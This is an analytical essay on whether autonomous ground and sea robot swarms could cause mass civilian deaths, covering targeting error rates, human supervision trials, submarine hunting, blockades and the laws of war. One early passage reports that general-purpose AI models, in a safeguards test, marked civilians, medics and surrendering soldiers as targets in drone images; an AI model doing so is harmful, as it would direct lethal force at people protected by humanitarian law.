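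The quadcopter classified both civilians and enemies well, and usually completed its mission. But it did badly at holding back when a target was close to civilians, even in the easier scenarios. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. So a weapon can classify everyone correctly and still attack in a way that kills bystanders. The test simulated only one aircraft, so it doesn't give an error rate for a swarm, let alone one of ground robots or boats.

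General-purpose AI models have done worse at labelling. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they often marked civilians when asked to find targets in drone images. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) adds that they marked medics, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. However, the test was about safeguards, and these models were not built for use in weapons.

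Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the drone as fully autonomous. But *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), summarising a New York Times report, says operators had sent it towards a specific place. Ukrainian investigators believe the drone's software chose the final target.

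According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone was trying to reach a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the debris killed the three people. It may have recognised the petrol station correctly but flown badly, rather than mistaken civilians for soldiers. In that case, the deaths came from a decision to attack a place where civilians were likely to be.

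### Isolated and shared errors

Even very accurate software would make many mistakes in a large attack. Kallenborn estimated that it would take 39,000 drones to match the Nagasaki bomb. If each drone attacked once and had a 0.1% chance of choosing the wrong target, there would be 39 wrong attacks on average.

The risk is more serious if the drones all rely on one shared picture of the situation. If that picture has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 39 wrong attacks, but either every attack is right or all 39,000 are wrong. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of a drone that mistakes a school bus for a target and passes the error to the others, which then attack other school buses.

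Communication can also prevent errors. If three drones examined each target and decided by majority vote, and each drone independently made a mistake 0.1% of the time, their decision would be wrong about three times in a million.

| How errors arise | Average wrong attacks in 39,000 | A typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone errs independently | 39 | Usually between 27 and 51 |
| All drones share one error | 39 | 0 in 999 operations out of 1,000, and 39,000 in the other |
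| Majority of three, with independent errors | About 0.1 | Usually 0 |

The benefit of voting depends on the drones making independent errors, which is unlikely if they all run the same software. Three cameras at different angles may make up for a bad view, but not for a flaw in the training data. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) explains that a system can become systemically biased when its training data include too many or too few people of a particular age or skin colour. Drones with such a bias would repeat the same mistake even without communicating, so shared error is also a danger for drones en masse, as long as they choose their own targets.

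The number of civilians nearby matters as much as the error rate. A ground swarm in a city might detect 300,000 civilians and 1,000 soldiers. If it recognises every soldier but mistakes 0.1% of the civilians for soldiers, it selects 300 civilians, or 23% of its targets. A sea swarm with the same error rate that detects 500 merchant ships and ten warships would wrongly select half a ship on average, about 5% of its targets. Distinction can be easier at sea simply because there are fewer civilian objects to misidentify.

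The problem is worse on land, where a robot that waits for a month has many more chances to make mistakes than one that attacks at once. If each civilian had an independent 0.1% chance each day of being mistaken for a soldier, about 3% would be wrongly selected within 30 days, or almost 9,000 people in the imaginary city. In practice, the software would probably misidentify the same people repeatedly, so the total would be lower.

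### How many robots one person can supervise

People could catch some of these errors if they had time to check. As a swarm grows, its operators receive more video, warnings and requests for decisions. Kallenborn thinks their job would be hard even if they decided only on the use of force, because each decision depends on information from many distant sensors. An overworked operator may respond slowly or approve whatever the software suggests.

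At ten seconds per target, one person would need 108 hours to check 39,000 targets. A team of 108 people could do it in an hour, which a government could afford, though ten seconds is a short time to decide whether to kill somebody. At sea, $25 million would buy 91 drones, and one person could check a target for each in about 15 minutes. The number of targets alone is therefore little reason for navies to remove people from the decision. Jamming, or the difficulty of sending messages underwater, might be a better reason.

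Sudden changes in a swarm's size also affect people's attention. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewers had to say what colour it was. Adding two or four drones between clips made no consistent difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. The viewers weren't trained operators and had no weapons to control, so the experiment measured how well people keep track of a swarm, not how well they judge targets.

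The Pentagon's OFFSET programme tested supervision with real robots. It aimed to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023), a study of how often the vehicles blocked one another. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's part in the final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The team had up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

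A single commander usually directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander assigned a task, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable robots, which then planned their own routes. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. An algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a 100-point scale, where 60 or more meant overload.

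Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates, about 3%, reached that level. The share rose to 16% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day with communication failures. These figures are partly guesswork because the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers had to take visual workload from an existing model.

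Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but the result has limits:

- On the visitors' day the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, and 30 of the vehicles available were simulated.
- Both commanders in the study had helped to develop the system.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the supporting software. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also about OFFSET, describes a human team with five separate roles.

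In the OFFSET trial, the "hostiles" and "non-combatants" were printed tags that the robots read with their cameras and looked up in a table, so the trial didn't test whether robots can tell civilians from combatants. It showed that one person can send about a hundred robots to buildings and areas, but not that the same person can check a hundred targets.

One commander's experience suggests that checking would be much harder. The commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the robots. Once, the commander had to pick out simulated aircraft individually, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Telling civilians from combatants in combat would require this kind of attention to individual cases all the time.

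Speed can weaken human control even when people formally make every decision. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that a model with acceptable benchmark results may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that software that works by statistical inference has an unavoidable margin of error. A swarm commander would face both problems at once.

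### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

Human soldiers kill civilians by mistake too, and sometimes on purpose. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that machines may eventually discriminate better than they do. Kallenborn summarises six of his reasons:

- A robot is expendable, so it can wait longer before firing.
- Its sensors may be better than human senses.
- Fear and anger don't cloud its judgement.
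- It is less prone to see only what it expects.
- It can combine information from more sources, and faster.
- In a mixed team, it could report violations by people.

Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion and bias helps only if a robot's judgement is otherwise close to a person's. He also argues that robots are valuable enough for armies to want to protect them. This second argument is weak for cheap robots, which armies already send on missions without expecting them to survive.

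A stronger objection is that most of these advantages don't require full autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled robot is also out of danger and can wait before firing. Good sensors and software could help the operator notice a white flag. Arkin's argument supports autonomous targeting only where the machine would make a better final decision than a person with the same tools.

There is little evidence yet that these swarms can tell civilians from combatants. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of greater accuracy with reports from Gaza that software generating large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. The reports show that an army can use better software to attack more targets rather than to attack more carefully. They don't show how a fully autonomous weapon would perform, because people were still involved in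 the targeting decisions.

### The weapon and its use

Whether a swarm is indiscriminate depends on where people send it as well as on its software. Software that would be disastrous in a market could be acceptable against warships far from other shipping, or against other robots. Gas is also less dangerous to civilians in an empty desert, so the importance of location doesn't by itself distinguish swarms from traditional WMD. But nobody can keep gas from harming civilians once it reaches them, whereas better software or a human check could keep a swarm from harming some or all of them. So "inherently indiscriminate" is too strong even for AFADS, though "too indiscriminate to use near civilians" fits the REBAR result well.

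Precise weapons can also kill civilians when the choice of target is wrong. On 28 February 2026, a US attack hit a school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran. The school was in a converted naval-base building, according to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that US officials confirmed using AI in the wider operation to help analysts identify potential targets at unprecedented speed. That doesn't mean AI chose the school. A more accurate missile wouldn't have saved the children if the people who chose the target didn't know the building was a school.

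Russell thinks that both sides of the debate pay too much attention to accuracy. In Issues in Science and Technology, he points out that people who argue that autonomous weapons would protect civilians assume armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more groups used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon became more accurate. Better recognition would also make it easier to kill a particular group on purpose, which worries Russell more than accidents do.

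Russell's example of a weapon misused in practice is less convincing. He cites a UN report that Kargu drones hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and says this violated the rule of military necessity. But the law generally allows attacks on retreating fighters unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight. His argument about deliberate killing doesn't depend on this case, since governments and armed groups have often chosen to kill civilians with much less precise weapons.

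The danger of deliberate selection is greater on land than at sea. A ground robot with good recognition software could pick out individuals in a street or at a checkpoint. A sea drone could choose a ship by its flag, owner or cargo, but its explosion could kill anyone aboard. Deliberate attacks on shipping are still a real danger. The civilian ships hit in the Black Sea in 2026 are far too numerous to have all been mistaken for warships.

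## Could ground or sea swarms cause mass deaths indirectly?

The estimates so far count only people killed directly by robots or boats. But in many wars hunger and disease have killed more people than weapons have, and a nuclear war could kill millions. A land or sea swarm might contribute to such deaths by exposing a country's missile submarines, cutting off food and medical care, or carrying a payload more dangerous than the swarm itself.

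### Finding missile submarines

Missile submarines carry long-range nuclear weapons and spend months hidden at sea. Williams (2020), in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, counts about nine nuclear-armed states, six of which have such submarines or seem to be planning them. An enemy that destroyed every missile silo and air base would still face retaliation from the submarines. That threat deters a first strike only while the submarines stay hidden.

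Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, a non-proliferation scholar at the Middlebury Institute, studied what swarms could mean for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their summary in War on the Rocks, *Drones of Mass Destruction*, suggests that underwater, surface and aerial drones could work together to search the ocean for submarines, then follow or attack them. A state that thought an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces might build more weapons, take more risks in a crisis, or fire early for fear of losing its missiles. Nuclear weapons would cause the deaths, and the swarm that set off the crisis might be unarmed.

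The main obstacle to tracking submarines with drones is the size of the ocean. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, imagines underwater drones that take turns following American submarines across 10 million square kilometres. When one drone runs low on power, another must be close enough to receive its signal and take over. If a signal carries 10 kilometres, each drone can cover a 10-by-10-kilometre square, so the fleet needs 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 100,000 drones, plus many more in repair or in transit. Ten kilometres is a generous assumption, because the submarine might detect a signal loud enough to carry that far.

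The number falls quickly as the spacing grows, since doubling the distance between drones cuts the fleet to a quarter:

| Distance between drones | Drones for 3 million sq km | Drones for 10 million sq km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 km | 7,500 | 25,000 |
| 50 km | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| 100 km | 300 | 1,000 |

Stefanick estimates that Russia's missile submarines patrol roughly three million square kilometres of sea, and that China's patrol an area of about the same size. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. For comparison, Strachan (2026) reports in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* that the US Navy's oceanographic office has aimed to have more than 50 underwater gliders at work worldwide, which only collect data about the water.

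The larger fleets might be affordable if each drone cost no more than a Ukrainian Magura boat. At that price, 100,000 drones would cost about $27 billion, less than the cost of three of America's new missile submarines. But a Magura can't follow a nuclear submarine underwater for weeks. A drone capable of that would need to be very quiet and at least as fast as its target, and Stefanick expects that giving it a small reactor would push its cost towards that of a crewed attack submarine.

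Drones that keep moving can search more water than drones that wait. Stefanick works through a search by ten crewed attack submarines for five missile submarines, each somewhere in its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres. A searcher that hears 10 kilometres to either side and travels at 10 kilometres an hour sweeps 4,800 square kilometres a day. Two searchers would therefore cover a zone in 63 days if the target stayed still. Because it moves, it can slip into water they have already checked, and the chance of finding it becomes

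**chance = 1 − e^(−area swept ÷ area of the zone)**

To have a 95% chance of finding each one, the searchers have to sweep an area three times the size of the zone, which takes about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is then 0.95⁵, or 77%, compared with about 10% after 60 days. These figures leave out false alarms, decoys and attacks on the searchers. A first strike would also have to destroy all five at nearly the same time, because a single survivor could still destroy dozens of cities.

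By the same formula, a swarm of 375 vehicles could reach 95% in one zone in a day if each vehicle could detect sound as well as a crewed submarine. If each could detect sound only within one kilometre, the swarm would need 3,750 vehicles. That fleet would be large but not absurd, so the size of the area alone doesn't rule out the swarm.

False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose 100,000 sensors each check for submarines once a minute and give a false alarm once in every million checks. They would still raise 144 false alarms a day, several times the number of missile submarines in all the world's navies. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real submarines.

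### The debate over "transparent oceans"

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University, makes the best-known argument that submarines will no longer be able to hide. It concludes that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. Bradbury and colleagues expect that better concealment will only lower the probability from "very likely" to "likely".

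They reached this result by breaking the question into smaller ones, such as whether underwater communication will improve enough for drones to form a dense network of sensors. They first gave each answer an even chance, then judged how strongly one development would lead to another and combined these judgements in software that intelligence analysts use. "Likely" means a probability of about 75%. Williams, who worked on the study, calls the model "inherently subjective" and expects its probabilities to change as evidence comes in. The result is a structured expert opinion about technology three decades away, based on no measurements of how well any sensor finds submarines.

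Bradbury and colleagues define a transparent ocean as one where sensors can detect large objects such as submarines. But a first strike requires the attacker to identify every missile submarine, keep track of them all and destroy them before any can fire. Their forecast of a transparent ocean could therefore come true without making such an attack possible.

CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues more specifically that drones are suited to using active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo. Active sonar reveals the position of the vessel using it, which is dangerous for a crewed submarine, but a navy can accept losing some drones. CSIS expects advanced systems to detect submarines at tens to thousands of kilometres, though it cites work from 1995 and says little public information exists. Baker (2024) also warns in *Unmanned Vessels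 Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that uncrewed vessels could one day leave the American fleet vulnerable.

The detection ranges that Stefanick reports are much shorter than 100 kilometres. If drones could reliably hear a quiet submarine at that distance, the fleet in the table would shrink to one a large navy could buy. One study of the Yellow Sea gives 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a particular active sonar, though longer ranges are possible. A Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, between Japanese islands, estimates that an American array towed behind a ship would hear a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres. Large arrays on the seabed do better, at 5 to 63 kilometres, but a small drone can't carry one.

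Sensors are more useful in narrow waters. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so a line of 25 sensors, each with a detection range of 5 kilometres in both directions, could in theory span it. But Chinese missile submarines can stay on their own side of the strait. Stefanick argues that new technology will help the defender more, because a country can install sensors in its own waters, repair them and send aircraft to investigate what they detect. Underwater drones might then make missile submarines safer by finding the attack submarines hunting them.

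*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), the newest detailed study, agrees that missile submarines will probably stay hidden. It examined quantum sensors, artificial intelligence, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only AI analysis of passive sonar data improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Finabel (2026), a European military cooperation body, also describes them as nearly invulnerable today.

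Governments are nevertheless building these networks. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China wants to use AI to link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, but that the system was still in development. He thought AI was unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult. In November 2026, Britain announced £90 million for drones, sensors and AI to hunt Russian submarines (Ministry of Defence, *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*, 2026). The head of the navy expects the network, Atlantic Net, to be operational within months (Allison, *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*, 2026). It will give warships earlier warning that a submarine is nearby (Bahtic, *Royal Navy gets £90M funding injection for drones, sensors and AI*,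 2026), which is much easier than tracking a whole fleet of submarines.

There is therefore only weak evidence that underwater swarms could disarm a nuclear power within the next 20 years. A government could still wrongly believe that its submarines were exposed. Stefanick also warns that ordinary naval fighting near a missile submarine's patrol area could unintentionally threaten it. A few drones hunting attack submarines there could cause alarm long before anybody had 100,000 drones. The stakes justify taking this risk seriously, but there isn't enough evidence to usefully estimate how much swarms would add to it.

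### Siege and blockade

Blockades and sieges have killed on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. German officials attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the Allied blockade of the First World War, and a later study put the number at about 424,000. Around 800,000 or more civilians died in the German siege of Leningrad, mostly from hunger. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war in Yemen had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, nearly 60% of them from indirect causes such as hunger, disease and lack of medical care. That estimate doesn't separate the effects of the blockade from those of the fighting and economic collapse.

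The number of deaths in a siege depends on how many people are trapped and for how long, and hardly at all on how many people each weapon kills. One of the international criteria for famine is two deaths a day per 10,000 people. At that rate, a city of 300,000 would lose 60 people a day and about 12,500 in seven months, as many as the $500 aerial drones killed in the $25 million example. The 714 ground robots that the same money buys could not plausibly kill that many people in an attack, but a few hundred might make the roads into a city too dangerous for food lorries and ambulances.

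The possibility that ground robots could enforce a siege is the best argument for treating them as a mass-casualty threat, because a siege uses their endurance and does not require them to chase anyone. Using robots also reduces the number of soldiers a siege needs, and no soldier has to fire on an aid convoy in person.

Keeping the roads closed for seven months would be hard, though. Even a hybrid robot runs for only days, so the besieging army would have to refuel and repair its robots while the defenders attacked them with cheap drones. Ground robots also can't stop supplies that arrive by air. The robots would be most useful to an army that already had the city surrounded, and that army could probably starve the city without them.

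Landmines can close a road more cheaply than robot swarms, and they last for decades without fuel. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners against mines, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2023, including 1,983 deaths. Those numbers cover dozens of countries and leave out people who went hungry because they couldn't reach their fields. They show that weapons left in place can kill civilians long after a battle, but they don't measure how many people die when such weapons cut off a city.

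Robots could be less harmful than mines in one respect, because a commander could order them to let an ambulance through or to leave when the war ended, whereas a buried mine stays until somebody clears it. But a commander could also use this control to keep food out.

Small aerial drones can also isolate a town, despite their short flights, if pilots keep sending new ones. UN investigators reported in 2025 that Russian drones had killed almost 150 civilians in and around Kherson in southern Ukraine and had hit ambulances. Many residents left. No comparable record exists for ground robots, so the evidence that drones can cut people off from help is still limited to aerial ones.

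Naval mines are the closest comparison for sea swarms. In 1945 American aircraft laid about 12,000 of them around Japan in a campaign called Operation Starvation, which sank or damaged some 670 ships. Japan surrendered before anyone could tell how many people the food shortage would have killed. Stefanick notes that clearing mines is slow and that navies can now control some minefields remotely. Laying an effective minefield takes large stocks and many trips, so mines are most practical near a coast. Underwater drones could lay some of them, and Horowitz lists mine-laying among the likely uses of China's largest underwater drone, which is about 40 metres long.

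A blockade can work without sinking many ships, because shipowners and insurers respond to the risk. The Houthis' attacks in the Red Sea killed few sailors, but traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half in 2024. Most ships took the longer route around Africa, and their cargo arrived late and at greater cost. A blockade is much deadlier for a country that imports most of its food through a few ports and has no good route over land. Sea drones could probably help enforce one, but patrol boats or mines could do so without them. None of these methods requires the vehicles to coordinate, so the danger comes much more from sustaining the blockade and from the decision to starve people than from swarming.

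### Vehicles that carry aircraft

Ground robots and sea drones have already launched aerial drones, including those that Ukrainian boats carried towards Russian air defences. Larger carriers are appearing too. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that in November 2026 the *Sichuan*, a 40,000-ton Chinese assault ship, launched and recovered a stealthy aerial drone for the first time. The *Sichuan* has a crew, but China also has an uncrewed research ship, the *Zhu Hai Yun*, which some observers call a drone mothership. Its operators say its purpose is purely scientific.

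When drones launched from a carrier kill people, the danger still comes mainly from the drones. In the formula for aerial attacks, the carrier raises the share of drones that reach people but doesn't change the number of deaths per arrival. The carrier also doesn't have to be a robot. Ukraine launched the drones in Operation Spiderweb from ordinary lorries inside Russia.

The source of danger is harder to identify in a mixed swarm. An unarmed ground robot might watch a street and send what it sees to armed aircraft, which then attack without a person's approval. Without the robot, the aircraft might be unable to find anyone. In that case it makes more sense to judge the whole system, including the software that connects its parts. Mass killing by such a system is still hypothetical, and would depend mostly on how many armed aircraft the swarm had.

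### Nuclear, chemical and biological payloads

Kallenborn and Bleek reach different conclusions about nuclear weapons than about chemical and biological ones. They think swarms could help both the attacker and the defender in a nuclear conflict. They don't know which would gain more, but they think help for the defender would probably matter more, because nuclear weapons are already so destructive that better delivery changes little.

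Kallenborn and Bleek think swarms would help attackers much more than defenders in the use of chemical and biological weapons. These weapons are often unreliable, which is one reason most armies have given them up, and swarms could make them more useful. That could weaken the norms against them and encourage more countries to acquire them. Swarms could also help detect such weapons and clean up after an attack, but War on the Rocks presents these benefits as less significant. Kallenborn and Bleek add that armies will not necessarily return to these weapons if they become more usable, since law, public opinion and political leaders may all be obstacles.

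The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast based on what the technology might do, not on any recorded attack. It also covers little about ground robots and boats. Its hypothetical chemical attack uses hundreds of airborne drones, and vehicles on and under the water appear mainly as submarine hunters.

If a swarm did carry one of these weapons, the payload would make it a WMD. Kallenborn writes in his Air Force study that delivery by swarm "does not change the nature of the WMD agent". Coordination might make an attack more effective, but the weapon would be a WMD without it.

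A single underwater drone carrying a nuclear warhead is a weapon of mass destruction, even if it never communicates with another vehicle. Russia's Poseidon is the clearest example. It is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered vehicle about 24 metres long that can carry a nuclear warhead. President Putin said in July 2026 that work on it had reached its "final stage", according to O'Connor. North Korea also claims to have tested a nuclear-capable underwater drone.

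Kallenborn and Bleek also suggest that better targeting could make chemical and biological weapons more discriminate, and so less objectionable to some people. That possibility complicates the moral case against WMD. Kallenborn's case against armed, fully autonomous swarms is that they are indiscriminate. If accuracy were the only moral test, a precise chemical weapon might pass it while an inaccurate swarm with ordinary bullets failed. Most governments reject even accurate chemical weapons, which suggests that they object to the poison itself as well as to the risk to bystanders.

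## Which laws already limit them?

No treaty bans robot swarms outright, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons however accurately an army uses them. But the law of war governs attacks with any weapon, and most of its rules apply to a swarm whether or not governments class it as a WMD. Older treaties on landmines, sea mines and the seabed may also cover some robots, though they were written for much simpler devices.

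### Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not joined, but most of its rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as legally required.

Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or "the effects of which cannot be limited as required" by the protocol. If a ground robot can't tell farmers from fighters, its users can't direct it at a military objective in a village. Users also can't limit the effects of a swarm that spreads one robot's mistake to all the others.

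Article 51 also sets the rule of proportionality, which bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule has no fixed ratio, so somebody has to weigh the value of a target against the lives around it. Many lawyers think only a person can do that. Others reply that a commander does the weighing before launch, and that the software only has to stay within the area and time the commander allowed. This argument is stronger for a boat that attacks a warship within the hour than for a ground robot that waits a month on a street, because the number of civilians nearby may change greatly during that month.

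Under Article 49, the protocol's rules on attacks apply to naval warfare only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. When a sea drone attacks a ship, lawyers therefore rely mostly on customary law and the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law that lawyers and naval officers finished in 1994. The manual applies much the same principles as the protocol to merchant ships.

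The law also covers the most plausible way ground robots could cause mass deaths, which is by helping to starve a city. Under Article 54, "starvation of civilians as a method of warfare is prohibited." Lawyers disagree about whether this bans a siege that aims to starve only the soldiers in a city but also leaves civilians hungry. Using robots doesn't change that dispute, and a commander who orders them to stop food lorries is as responsible as one who orders soldiers to do it.

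### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers normally consider only the weapon's expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has its own policy of legal review. Only a minority of states are known to review weapons regularly, they rarely publish the results, and no international body checks the reviews.

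Swarms are hard to review because the group may behave differently from each robot. Even for one robot, reviewers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95% confident that it chooses the wrong target in fewer than one attack in 1,000. Trials in which many robots share one picture of the battlefield aren't independent, so a test with 100 robots may provide little more evidence than a test with one. A software update could also invalidate earlier results.

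Governments are still working out how to conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on the subject, which Australia convened in Geneva.

### Whether large swarms are unlawful as such

Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues that large drone swarms could never pass an Article 36 review. Her argument applies to autonomous weapons in any domain, including land and sea. She says that no operator could control thousands of them and that AI is too brittle and biased to take over the task. She concludes that a large swarm is disproportionate by nature as well as indiscriminate.

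For the legal standard, she draws on dissents by two judges of the International Court of Justice, who thought nuclear weapons could not comply with the law of war. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the court said that using nuclear weapons "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but it declined to conclude that their use would be unlawful in every circumstance. If the court would not declare every use of nuclear weapons unlawful, it is unlikely to do so for robots with conventional explosives.

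The usual reply is that a weapon's lawfulness depends on how people use it. A 2007 judgment supports this, in which a UN tribunal convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić of crimes that included firing cluster rockets at Zagreb during the war in Croatia. The judges called the rocket system an indiscriminate weapon, but their reasons were its poor accuracy at that range and its use against a crowded city. By the same reasoning, a swarm that would be unlawful against a crowded city could be lawful against a fleet far from other ships.

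A government can't use this reply if its swarm is unpredictable everywhere. Viveros Álvarez would be right about such a swarm, but testing would have to show that it is unpredictable, since size alone doesn't prove it. Her argument also applies to far fewer ground and sea swarms than aerial ones. She expects control to fail in swarms of thousands, while the $25 million in the earlier examples buys 714 ground robots or 91 sea drones. One commander has already directed about a hundred robots in a trial, although he or she didn't have to check targets.

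Viveros Álvarez also makes an argument that doesn't depend on size, which is that crimes against humanity can take place in peacetime, when the law of war doesn't apply. A government that sent robots to kill part of its own population could be guilty of them if the attack was widespread or systematic. She goes too far in suggesting that any use of a WMD would qualify, because the attack must also be directed against civilians. But the law is already clear on the deliberate killing that worries Stuart Russell, and the difficulty is enforcing it.

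### Waiting ground robots and landmines

Unlike the rules on indiscriminate attack, the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans its parties from ever using, making or stockpiling anti-personnel mines, even in places with no civilians. If a waiting robot counted as such a mine, the ban would apply even if the robot could recognise soldiers perfectly.

The convention defines a mine as "a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground" and set off by a person or vehicle. An anti-personnel mine is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Neither definition requires a pressure plate. Russia's POM-3 is plainly a mine, and it uses a sensor that detects footsteps through the ground. A camera that detects a person does a similar job to that sensor.

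Lawyers can still disagree about whether the treaty covers a robot that drives to a roadside, parks and explodes when somebody approaches. Read literally, the treaty would not cover it, because nobody has "placed" the robot and it is a vehicle rather than a munition. A reading based on the treaty's purpose would cover it however it got there, because the drafters wanted to get rid of weapons that wait for a victim to set them off. The purpose-based reading seems better for a robot that stays put and destroys itself, but weaker for one that patrols, returns to base and can be called back.

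The convention probably doesn't cover robots that shoot, because a person's presence makes them fire rather than explode. It may therefore ban a parked robot with a small explosive but allow one with a machine gun that could kill many more people.

Amended Protocol II of 1996 is looser than the Ottawa treaty, but it binds countries that stayed out of Ottawa, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. It is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. The protocol restricts mines on land, including anti-vehicle mines, but doesn't ban them all. It defines anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" for people to set off, and the word "primarily" isn't in Ottawa's definition. This gives governments more room to argue that a robot built to attack both vehicles and people isn't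 an anti-personnel mine.

| What the waiting robot does | Ottawa Convention | Amended Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| Explodes when its software detects a person | Arguably banned | Arguably restricted as an anti-personnel mine |
| Explodes when its software detects a tank | Not banned | Arguably restricted as an anti-vehicle mine |
| Explodes when an operator gives the command | Not banned | Probably not restricted as a mine |
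| Shoots people with a gun | Probably not banned | Probably not restricted |

Amended Protocol II would be awkward to apply to robots. Its parties have to record where they lay mines, but such a record is of little use if the mine can drive away. Outside fenced and guarded areas, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If these limits applied to 714 robots, about 71 could still be dangerous after a month and fewer than one after four months. The protocol accepts a battery running out as a backup to self-destruction, but only if the battery's loss of power is "irreversible", so a rechargeable robot would need another way to disable itself permanently.

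The Ottawa Convention is also losing members in the places where ground robots are most likely to fight. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all because of the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation. Other parties dispute its right to suspend, because under Article 20 a withdrawal can't take effect while the country is at war. All six remain bound by Amended Protocol II, but their decisions make governments less likely to broaden the Ottawa definition to cover new machines.

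### Drifting and waiting sea drones

Amended Protocol II doesn't apply to anti-ship mines at sea. The main treaty on those is the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which delegates negotiated after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had sunk merchant ships. It deals with three dangers:

- Drifting contact mines must become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them".
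- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.
- Nobody may use torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark".

Taken literally, the rules on mines cover only "automatic contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. That excludes a sea drone that waits with its engine off and picks out ships by camera or sound. It also excludes most modern naval mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. Some lawyers therefore think the convention covers only contact mines. Others think its principles now bind states as customary law, whatever sets off the weapon. The San Remo Manual supports the broader view, since its one-hour limit applies to all free-floating mines.

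The broader view raises the harder question of what counts as controlling an autonomous drone. If control requires a person who can intervene, a drifting underwater drone may no longer be under control once it dives too deep for radio, and it would have to become harmless an hour later. If the drone's own software counts as control, the one-hour limit might never apply. The first reading fits the text better because the rule refers to "the person" who laid the mine.

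A one-hour limit also provides much less safety with a drone than with a mine. A mine drifting in a current of two kilometres an hour travels two kilometres before it has to be harmless, while a powered boat at 70 kilometres an hour could travel 70, perhaps into a busy shipping lane.

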